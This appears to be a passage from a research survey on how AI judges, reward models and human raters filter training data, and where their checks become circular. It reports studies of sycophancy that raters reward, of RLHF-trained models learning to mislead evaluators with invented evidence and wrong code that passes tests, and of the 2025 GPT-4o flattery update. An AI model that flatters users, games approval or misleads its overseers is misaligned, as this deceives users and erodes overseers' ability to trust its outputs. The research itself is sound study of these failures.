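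The words came from psychologists' lists for two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". *Communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". As answers to the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the negative questions.

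Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, even before the models were trained as assistants. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, they trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

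About 100,000 comparisons from a second dataset were enough to close the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap from the other two remained after the same amount of training. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the base models, and may be higher for other values. Two public reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its values.

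The base model's values probably persist because preference training corrects only what the comparisons cover. Few raters choose between an answer that praises love and one that praises freedom, so the base model's ranking of the two may barely change.

If the generator and the reward model have the same base model, selection can strengthen a bias they share. Suppose a generator names love as the greatest thing in 60% of its answers and freedom in the other 40%, and the reward model scores love 0.4 points higher than freedom. One round of exponential weighting at β = 1 raises love's share to 69%. A reward model with a different base might favor freedom instead. Christian and colleagues did not train a generator on their scores, so nobody has measured how large this effect is in practice.

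Neither answer is wrong, so an answer key would not reveal the shift. The evidence also comes mainly from single words. Earlier work by Christian and others found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several words, but this does not show that these leanings affect which of two long answers a reward model prefers.

### From test answers to open-ended text

Most of these correlations come from multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. They are good evidence that one language model is not an independent check on another's factual claims. They don't show what share of a generator's mistakes would pass a filter for essays or advice, and that share could be higher or lower than the test results suggest.

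It could be lower because a test offers only a few wrong options, which makes models more likely to pick the same one. A generator writing freely can make an odd mistake that the judge would never make. A long answer may also contain a contradiction that reveals the mistake.

A judge could pass more of a generator's errors than the two models have in common, because it can accept a mistake it wouldn't make itself. For example, a judge that might never have invented a particular book title may still accept a citation to that nonexistent book in a well-written paragraph. Tests that compare two models' own answers don't detect this kind of failure.

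Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error that the judge misses. Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of containing such an error. If these chances are independent, about 18% of such answers contain at least one. A judge that performs very well on individual claims could therefore approve many flawed answers.

These tests also don't score flattery or padding, so their results provide little evidence about either. Two models with unrelated factual errors may both reward an answer for agreeing with the user.

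A more direct measurement would be to mark the faults in the generator's own long answers and count how many of the faulty answers the judge accepts. An external verifier can do much of the marking for mathematics and code, but advice, essays and conversation usually need human raters, who may like some of the faults that the judge accepts.

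## Studies of human raters and what they approve of

Human raters did not learn from the same data as the generator, so they should share fewer of its factual errors than another model would. A rater who looks up the rice harvest will reject an outdated figure, even if many models repeat it.

Raters have less of an advantage in filtering out a bias that came from raters' approval. Suppose a generator learned to flatter because raters kept choosing flattering answers. If the developer hires similar raters to filter its outputs, they will favor flattering answers too. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such choices can learn the same preference.

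How much harm this does depends on how often raters choose flattery. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are flattering and a rater keeps one of two answers to each prompt. Both answers flatter in 9% of pairs, and exactly one does in 42%. If the rater keeps the flattering answer in 60% of these mixed pairs, the share of flattering answers among those kept rises to 34%. If the rater keeps it in 40%, the share falls to 26%.

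### What preference data reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference of this kind in choices that raters had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more friendly, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

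Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The analysis did not distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user because the user was right.

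*From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026) made that separation by using an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table compares the answers raters preferred with the ones they rejected. Each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

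| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, this preference was much stronger when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim. The order was reversed in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

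The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is worst when the person who holds the false belief also rates the answers. The support is weak because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user's moral claim was invalid, so human raters do not always reward unwarranted agreement.

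### Persuasive answers and raters who cannot check them

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. For each one, a model wrote a paragraph refuting it and another defending it. To make the defence as convincing as possible, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers, who were told not to look anything up, compared each pair. They usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

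The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar trouble, preferring the sycophantic paragraph to the full refutation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the sycophantic paragraph to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", in 95% of all cases. That figure is less informative about truthfulness, because a bare correction is a poor answer in other ways.

Best-of-N selection with this reward model reduced some sycophancy. With up to 32 candidates from an ordinary generator, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sycophancy fell further when the researchers had the same reward model score the conversation with an added request for truthful answers.

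The reward model did much worse when the generator was a model instructed to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge could find a truthful answer among 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, but the reward model picked one only about 25% of the time. This result can't be attributed entirely to human raters, because the reward model was trained on a mix of human and AI judgments.

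Those misleading answers came from a model that the researchers had told to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on approval has a similar effect. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right.
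- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes, and could write their own tests and run the program.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each one. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their raters tended to write only a few simple tests.

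| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

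The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests, but wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

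For a filter, the rise in approved errors matters most. Suppose a generator is right half the time and raters approve 70% of its correct answers. If they also approve 41% of its wrong answers, 63% of the approved answers are correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, only 52% are correct, barely more than the 50% before filtering.

Giving the people who supply training labels more time may not prevent the rise in approval of wrong answers. The judgments behind the first row came from people with no time limit, yet approval rose as much as it did with Chatbot Arena votes. The model may have exploited mistakes that the reward model made and those people did not, but the new raters were still misled by the resulting answers.

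### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

People find some faults easier to reject than do the models that replace them as raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature they made 100 pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions came from the same model. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges judged each pair.

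People preferred the longer version in 34% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 21%. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% and the version with more jargon in 48%. If 30% of a generator's answers were padded and one answer was kept from each pair, human raters choosing at these rates would cut the padded share to 23%, while the reward models would raise it to 34%.

People and reward models also differed on vagueness. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. People and reward models shared a strong preference for lists, at about 90%.

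People offered less protection against sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so on average their choices would neither remove sycophancy nor increase it. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but the AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Replacing human raters with one of these AI judges could therefore increase sycophancy in the training data.

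Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models to see how much of the models' preferences came from the training labels. They treat these labels as human choices, although the collection combines several datasets. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The labels can therefore explain much of the preference for lists, less of the preference for jargon, and little of the preference for padding or vagueness. The average correlation between having one of the five features and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences. Retraining on corrected examples weakened several of these preferences, but that doesn't establish where they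 came from.

The human raters also often disagreed with each other. Among pairs with a majority, the reported agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though these raters could also declare a tie. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, but some of those majorities were probably little better than chance. The difference in how often people and models chose longer answers is firmer evidence than their disagreement on individual pairs.

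### How people rate assistants that flatter them

Raters may find flattery harder to resist when they are the ones being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or did not. In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and a single AI answer. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

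The sycophantic model also left people more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. This makes the problem more circular, because a flattering answer can change the belief the rater would use to judge it.

In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Developers might therefore get different labels if they asked raters which advice was most useful rather than which assistant they preferred.

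However, more flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the model's ordinary behaviour. When a simulated user pushed back on their answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

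In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written. Both groups rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

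A filter based on satisfaction would thus tend to remove the most accurate version. Trial users similarly liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew. But the study's participants did not see the factual test on which the objective version did best, and their final emails were of similar quality whichever version they used. They may have been reacting to the objective version's tone, and a model that corrected people more gently might have kept their approval.

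People also seem to want only a limited amount of validation. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers about personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They gave neutral or affirmative answers higher quality ratings than either critical or sycophantic ones. If this holds elsewhere, repeated selection by such raters would settle on mild affirmation instead of ever-stronger flattery, just as the estimate in Yi and colleagues' model settles at the judge's centre. Mild affirmation is still the wrong response to a false belief, and it's harder to notice than effusive praise.

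### Raters who are tired or use AI tools

Raters also judge less carefully after long sessions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, and the three people agreed with each other less. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), one person labelling images was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The researchers picked that person because of the decline, so the case shows that this happens but not how common it is.

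Neither study involved choosing between two answers. Tired raters would probably harm a filter more by relying on shortcuts, such as picking the answer that looks more thorough or sounds kinder, than by choosing at random.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* predicts that raters under prolonged strain will come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. It proposes a way to test this but has no data from raters. In one illustration with invented numbers, strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. A pair of answers that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, which raises the validating answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other. The paper notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference rating.

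Raters who consult a language model may also reintroduce the shared errors that human judgment was meant to avoid. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, some with suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. They were also more confident than people who worked alone, but no faster. Language models scored higher when the researchers graded them against the assisted labels. A developer could mistake the higher scores for evidence that people and models agree independently.

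It is hard to know how often this happens in preference rating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about crowdworkers who write free-text answers. Of the 100 researchers with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. AI use could be harder to detect when raters just click on the better of two answers, because they leave no writing to examine, but they also have less reason to use AI for such a quick task. Some developers address the issue openly. For example, the guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cover both language models and web search.

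### When raters do better

Many of these results come from people working under poor conditions. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, but raters had three minutes. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the same questions. Raters also made fewer errors on the programs, which they could run, than on the arguments. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to running the programs alone, but one would expect such a gap if raters judge more accurately when they can check an answer.

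Expertise seems to help even where there is no answer key. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers who rated replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way, which suggests that experts are better at telling real support from a superficial imitation. In mathematics, Rao and colleagues' experts also caught more errors than AI judges did.

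The case for better rating conditions rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, and Sharma and colleagues did not test whether access to sources would have helped their crowdworkers. An experiment that gave the same answers to novices and experts, with short and long time limits and with and without sources, would show which of these changes is worth paying for. Even experts with ample time might prefer a tactful answer to an accurate one, since that preference doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

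It is also unclear how well these results apply to paid annotation at scale. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each participant at most three judgments per study, and Wen and colleagues paid bonuses for correct verdicts. A professional rater may judge answers all day for pay that doesn't depend on being right, which could make the errors worse. But professionals may have training, detailed guidelines and supervisors who check their work. Public preference datasets seldom record raters' workload, breaks or time on task, so outside researchers can't tell which influence is stronger.

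## What deployed pipelines show, and where their judgments become circular

Experiments usually test one judge on one kind of data, while developers combine several of each. The judges described in developers' technical reports range from reward models trained on human comparisons in 2023 to a model that grades its own answers in 2026.

### Reward models and model ratings in 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's six rounds of post-training for Llama 3. In each round, people compared answers from two recent models. The latest chat model then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one for training. The generator and the student were therefore usually successive versions of the same model.

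Meta also scored the resulting data in two ways. It counted a general English example as high quality if the reward model's score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model prompted as a judge gave it full marks for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two checks often disagreed. Meta kept examples that passed either check, because combining them found the most good examples in an internal test. The drawback is that a flawed example needs to pass only one check. If each check passes 20% of flawed examples and their errors are independent, 36% get through, compared with 4% if examples had to pass both.

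Many answers mix prose with code that can't run as written. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged these answers, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those with both points. This made benchmark results worse, mainly because the filter removed too many answers to hard prompts. Meta solved this by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed the judge. *CuratorKIT* (2026) automates a similar step, in which the generator rewrites a rejected answer to fix the weakness the judge identified, and the same judge scores it again. Rewriting keeps hard questions in the data, but it also gives the generator a second chance to pass the judge with a wrong answer.

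NVIDIA relied even more on synthetic data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half of which were used to train a reward model. The first generator was Mistral's Mixtral. NVIDIA trained an early Nemotron assistant on Mixtral's data, then used that assistant as the next generator.

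NVIDIA used a reward model to discard dialogues that scored below a threshold and to choose most of the preferred responses for preference training. It built the reward model on the Nemotron base model, so from the second round on, the generator, the reward model and the student were all Nemotron models. When a prompt had a known answer, or a program could check whether the response followed instructions, NVIDIA used the answer or the program instead of the reward model.

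### DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. A partly trained version of R1 generated several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Rules could check many of the answers. For others, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference answer. V3 and the generator were built on the same base model, but the reference answer gave V3 something outside both models to check against.

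Helpfulness can't be checked against a reference answer, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for it on V3's judgments. V3 compared two answers to each prompt four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall. These steps reduce the effects of position and length, but they wouldn't correct a bias toward flattery, which would affect all four verdicts.

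When DeepSeek trained against this reward model, the helpfulness score rose while results on Codeforces programming problems fell, a decline that the score alone would not have revealed. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. According to Lambert, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed much the same overall recipe as R1.

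Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, also from 2025, learned to use software tools partly from simulated tasks. According to Kimi's announcement, an AI judge scored each attempt against a written rubric and selected good attempts for training. During reinforcement learning, K2 also graded its own open-ended answers, while answers in mathematics and competition programming could be checked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists research systems with a similar design, including SSR-Zero, in which one model alternates between translating texts and grading the translations.

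*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends self-grading to hard-to-verify tasks in general. DeepSeek dropped separate reward models and had the model being trained judge answers against a rubric, so that training improved its writing and its judging together. DeepSeek still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. It reports that the method gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

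The method relies on the verification–generation gap, the idea that a model can judge better than it writes. It also lets the judge change along with the generator. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, this made an inaccurate judge worse, while a frozen copy of the judge did little harm. DeepSeek's human labels may prevent this decline.

### How far a filter can shift the data

A filter that keeps a share k of the candidates can make a trait at most 1/k times as common, even if the judge accepts every example that has the trait.

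*CM2* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for its filtering, which started with 310,000 model-written dialogues about using software tools. Formatting rules cut these to 280,000, and GPT-5 then cut them to 30,000. If every dialogue with a particular habit survived, a habit found in 5% of the original dialogues would appear in 5.5% after the first filter and 52% after the second.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) filtered software repair tasks instead of answers. Tests had already validated all 17,861 tasks. An AI judge then tried to break the tests by writing and running its own patches, and it rejected 30% of the tasks because their tests were too loose. The published counts imply that 7,500 tasks (42%) remained after these and other rejections.

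| Filter | Judge | Share kept | Most a trait can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CM2*, first step | Formatting rules | 90% | 1.1 times |
| *Marathoner* | Unit tests | 77% | 1.3 times |
| *Arctic-SWE* | AI judge that runs code | 42% | 2.4 times |
| *CM2*, second step | GPT-5 | 11% | 9.3 times |
| Llama 3, best of 10 to 30 | Reward model | 3–10% | 10 to 30 times |

Real effects should be far smaller, and a strict judge can remove a trait just as thoroughly. But in these pipelines, the filters that rely most on a model's judgment are also the strictest, so they are where its judgment can affect the data most.

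### Web text chosen by a model's ratings

Models also help select text that people wrote. To prepare Llama 3's pretraining data, Meta gave Llama 2's chat model a description of good quality and asked whether sample web pages met it. Meta then trained DistilRoberta, a much smaller model, to predict these ratings, because running Llama 2 on every page would have taken too much compute. Other classifiers trained on Llama 2's labels identified pages with code or mathematical reasoning, and another ranked pages in languages other than English.

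Filtering pages with Llama 2's ratings is less circular than filtering a model's own answers, because the pages contain facts that Llama 2 never learned. However, the ratings still affect which pages the next model trains on. A classifier trained on many ratings will smooth out Llama 2's random mistakes but keep its consistent preferences. If Llama 2 tended to mark down informal writing, the classifier would do the same on pages Llama 2 had never rated.

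Meta also tried a classifier that recognises the kind of page Wikipedia cites. Human editors set that standard, and they have their own preferences, but those preferences are less likely to match Llama 2's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

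OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI reported that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose the old reward scored flattering answers 0.25 points below others on average, and each of three changes raises their relative score by 0.1. Any one change leaves flattering answers 0.15 points behind, so modest training pressure reduces flattery, but all three together put them 0.05 points ahead, and flattery grows.

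The automated tests and the small user trial missed the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway because trial users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

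The episode is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be too sycophantic to keep in service. It also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate their own conversations reward agreement. It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update with each change left out. The ratings were used as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the episode is only indirect evidence about filters that select finished answers.

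### The circularity argument

The user trial had little chance of exposing a bias towards pleasing users, since it measured whether users were pleased. The same problem can affect any judge, and the argument has three premises:

1. The judge descends from models like the generator, or learned from their verdicts.
2. Developers measure the judge's reliability by its agreement with similar judges, or with people who share its tastes.
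3. A bias that the judge shares with whoever checks it does not lower that agreement.

It follows that high agreement cannot certify that a shared bias is absent. The argument doesn't establish that any such bias exists.

Choosing a judge by its agreement with raters can even favour the less accurate one. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, choosing correctly in 90 and picking a worse but flattering answer in the other 10. Judge A also picks the flattering answer in those 10 pairs and makes 10 mistakes elsewhere, so it agrees with the raters on 90 pairs but is right on only 80. Judge B makes the same 10 mistakes elsewhere but picks the better answer in the 10 flattery pairs, so it is right on 90 pairs but agrees with the raters on only 80.

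The first premise fits Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4 well. The second is partly true of how developers choose judges. NVIDIA used RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge prefers the answer marked as better. On its hardest chat pairs, a prompted language model was right 54% of the time and the reward model 87%, so NVIDIA switched to the reward model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 matched the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same benchmark. DeepSeek then had V3 give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions.

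These scores are good evidence that the judges have some skill, but they can't reveal a bias the judges share with the benchmark's labels. Testing the finished student with a related AI judge would add the problem of preference leakage, since such a judge may favour the student.

Meta's models show how one model's judgments can influence the next:

1. Meta trained the Llama 2 base model and turned it into a chat model. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, the largest version generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons chose the ones for further training.
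2. The resulting chat model then judged web pages for the next generation, and small classifiers learned to copy its ratings.
3. Llama 3 was the student, trained on web text that Meta had used such classifiers to select.
4. Llama 3 became both generator and judge. Its latest version wrote new answers, and earlier versions graded some of them.
5. The winning answers trained the next version of Llama 3.

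A preference that Llama 2 learned from its raters could influence Llama 3 this way even if Meta copied no weights between them. Nobody has measured whether this happened. The chain was also open to outside influence, because people wrote most of the web pages and compared new answers in every round.

### Where outside evidence enters

The circularity argument is weaker when a verdict depends on something other than the models' shared opinions. Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data it had generated did not help and could make it worse. Meta then added *execution feedback*, running the generated code and reporting any errors to the model. The model corrected about 20% of its solutions after they first failed. Meta kept only dialogues that passed every check, and it describes these checks as a source of truth.

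Llama 3's code checks were only partly external, because the model wrote its own unit tests. When a solution failed, the model could change either the code or the tests. If it had misunderstood the problem, both could share the error and still agree. DeepSeek handled this better for R1. A model wrote the code that generated test cases, but DeepSeek discarded tests that gave wrong results on known-correct programs and selected tests that caught known-incorrect ones.

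Giving the judge a source text can also keep its judgments from being circular. Meta had Llama 3 write a question about a passage from its pretraining data, answer it several times and then grade the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. A judge that has the passage can correct an error about the rice harvest that it would otherwise share. But if the passage gives the 2010 harvest as the 2020 figure, the judge will approve the error.

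Human labels help most with faults that people penalize and models don't, such as padding or vagueness. They help less with flattery. A developer can also count how often a habit appears across the whole dataset. Meta noticed too many apologies in its data, though each may have seemed reasonable on its own, and limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Even a fully circular judge can remove random error. DeepSeek-V3's average RewardBench score rose from 87.0% to 89.6% when DeepSeek took the majority of six of its votes. The extra votes added no outside information, but they cancelled out some of the model's inconsistent verdicts. A developer could use such a judge to remove many careless mistakes and still learn nothing about the biases the judge shares with the generator.

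### The claim that model judgment is circular by construction

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the stronger claim that when one language model judges another, the justification is "circular by construction", and that a better model cannot fix this. They write about AI agents that consult tools, but the argument also applies to training data.

They divide tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the world. A computation, such as sorting a list, transforms observations by a fixed rule. A generator, which for them includes any language model used as a judge, only proposes claims. Problems arise when a system records a proposal as an observation. For example, an agent might ask a second model whether a plan is risky and then store its answer, "high risk", as a fact.

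Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem assumes that a system treats model claims and tool results as the same kind of statement, accepts every tool result as an observation, and bases its assertions on them. Circularity follows almost directly from these assumptions. They acknowledge that the result is not empirical and that a system can avoid it by labelling where each claim came from. A training pipeline could do the same by recording whether its approval of each example came from a program, a document, a person or a model.

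Their case against better models is less convincing. They argue that a model's verdict remains weak support however accurate the model is, because it adds no observation. But suppose a developer has tested a judge on 1,000 answers of known quality and found it right on 950. The developer's observations then make the judge's verdict on the next answer of that kind real evidence, like the result of a medical test with a known error rate.

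The known cases used to test a judge have to resemble the new ones, so accuracy on arithmetic is no reason to trust its assessments of flattery. Whether those assessments are circular therefore depends on how the developer checked the judge. A judge that developers have compared only with other models fits Romanchuk and Bondar's description.

### Comparisons without the filter

Technical reports describe which judges developers use, but rarely what a student model would have learned without them. Developers usually change several things at once. NVIDIA's assistants, for example, improved from one round to the next, but the base model, the generator and the data also changed. Such improvements are therefore weak evidence that the judge helped, and they provide no evidence about any bias that nobody measured.

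*Arctic-SWE* includes a control group of 7,500 tasks without the judge's rewriting, but the judge had rejected most of them. Only 657, about 9%, came from the accepted set, whereas a random sample of the original tasks would contain about 42%. The control data are therefore probably worse than unfiltered data, and a comparison with them would exaggerate the benefit of filtering.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), from the software company JetBrains, provides a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained models on recorded attempts to repair software. Discarding attempts that failed the tests improved the share of problems solved by 2.4%. They then kept the failed attempts but had a critic model mark the faulty steps, so that the trained model would not learn to reproduce them. This raised the gain to 3.7%, for a final success rate of 32.2%. The critic recovered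 useful training material that filtering by tests alone would have discarded.

That result concerns programming, where tests show whether the student succeeded. A developer who filters conversations with a reward model could make the same kind of comparison for sycophancy, with random selection as the control.

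## Tests of ways to make the judge more independent

Unit tests, answer keys and proof checkers don't depend on a language model's opinions, so they are an obvious replacement for a biased judge. How much they help depends on whether the bias affects what they check. For example, an answer key won't filter out sycophantic praise at the start of a mathematics solution, because the praise doesn't change the final answer, but it will filter out solutions that agree with a user's wrong answer.

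### Errors in tests and answer keys

External verifiers also make mistakes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public set of software repair tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a fix earns a reward. Two AI models searched the tests for requirements missing from the task description. The researchers counted an error only when the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the description.

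They found such errors in 55% of 2,001 tasks. These tests favour solutions that resemble the original programmer's, which is itself a systematic bias. The opposite error was also common. On the tasks that survived the audit, about 26% of the different fixes that passed were wrong.

The researchers then trained a model with nine billion parameters on 512 audited tasks and, separately, on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Over three runs of each, training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a filter that takes much less work, brought no such gain. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference. The audit removed more than half of the tasks, and it still relied on AI models to decide whether an alternative fix was reasonable. When two of the researchers checked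 45 of the suspect requirements, both agreed with the models on 33.

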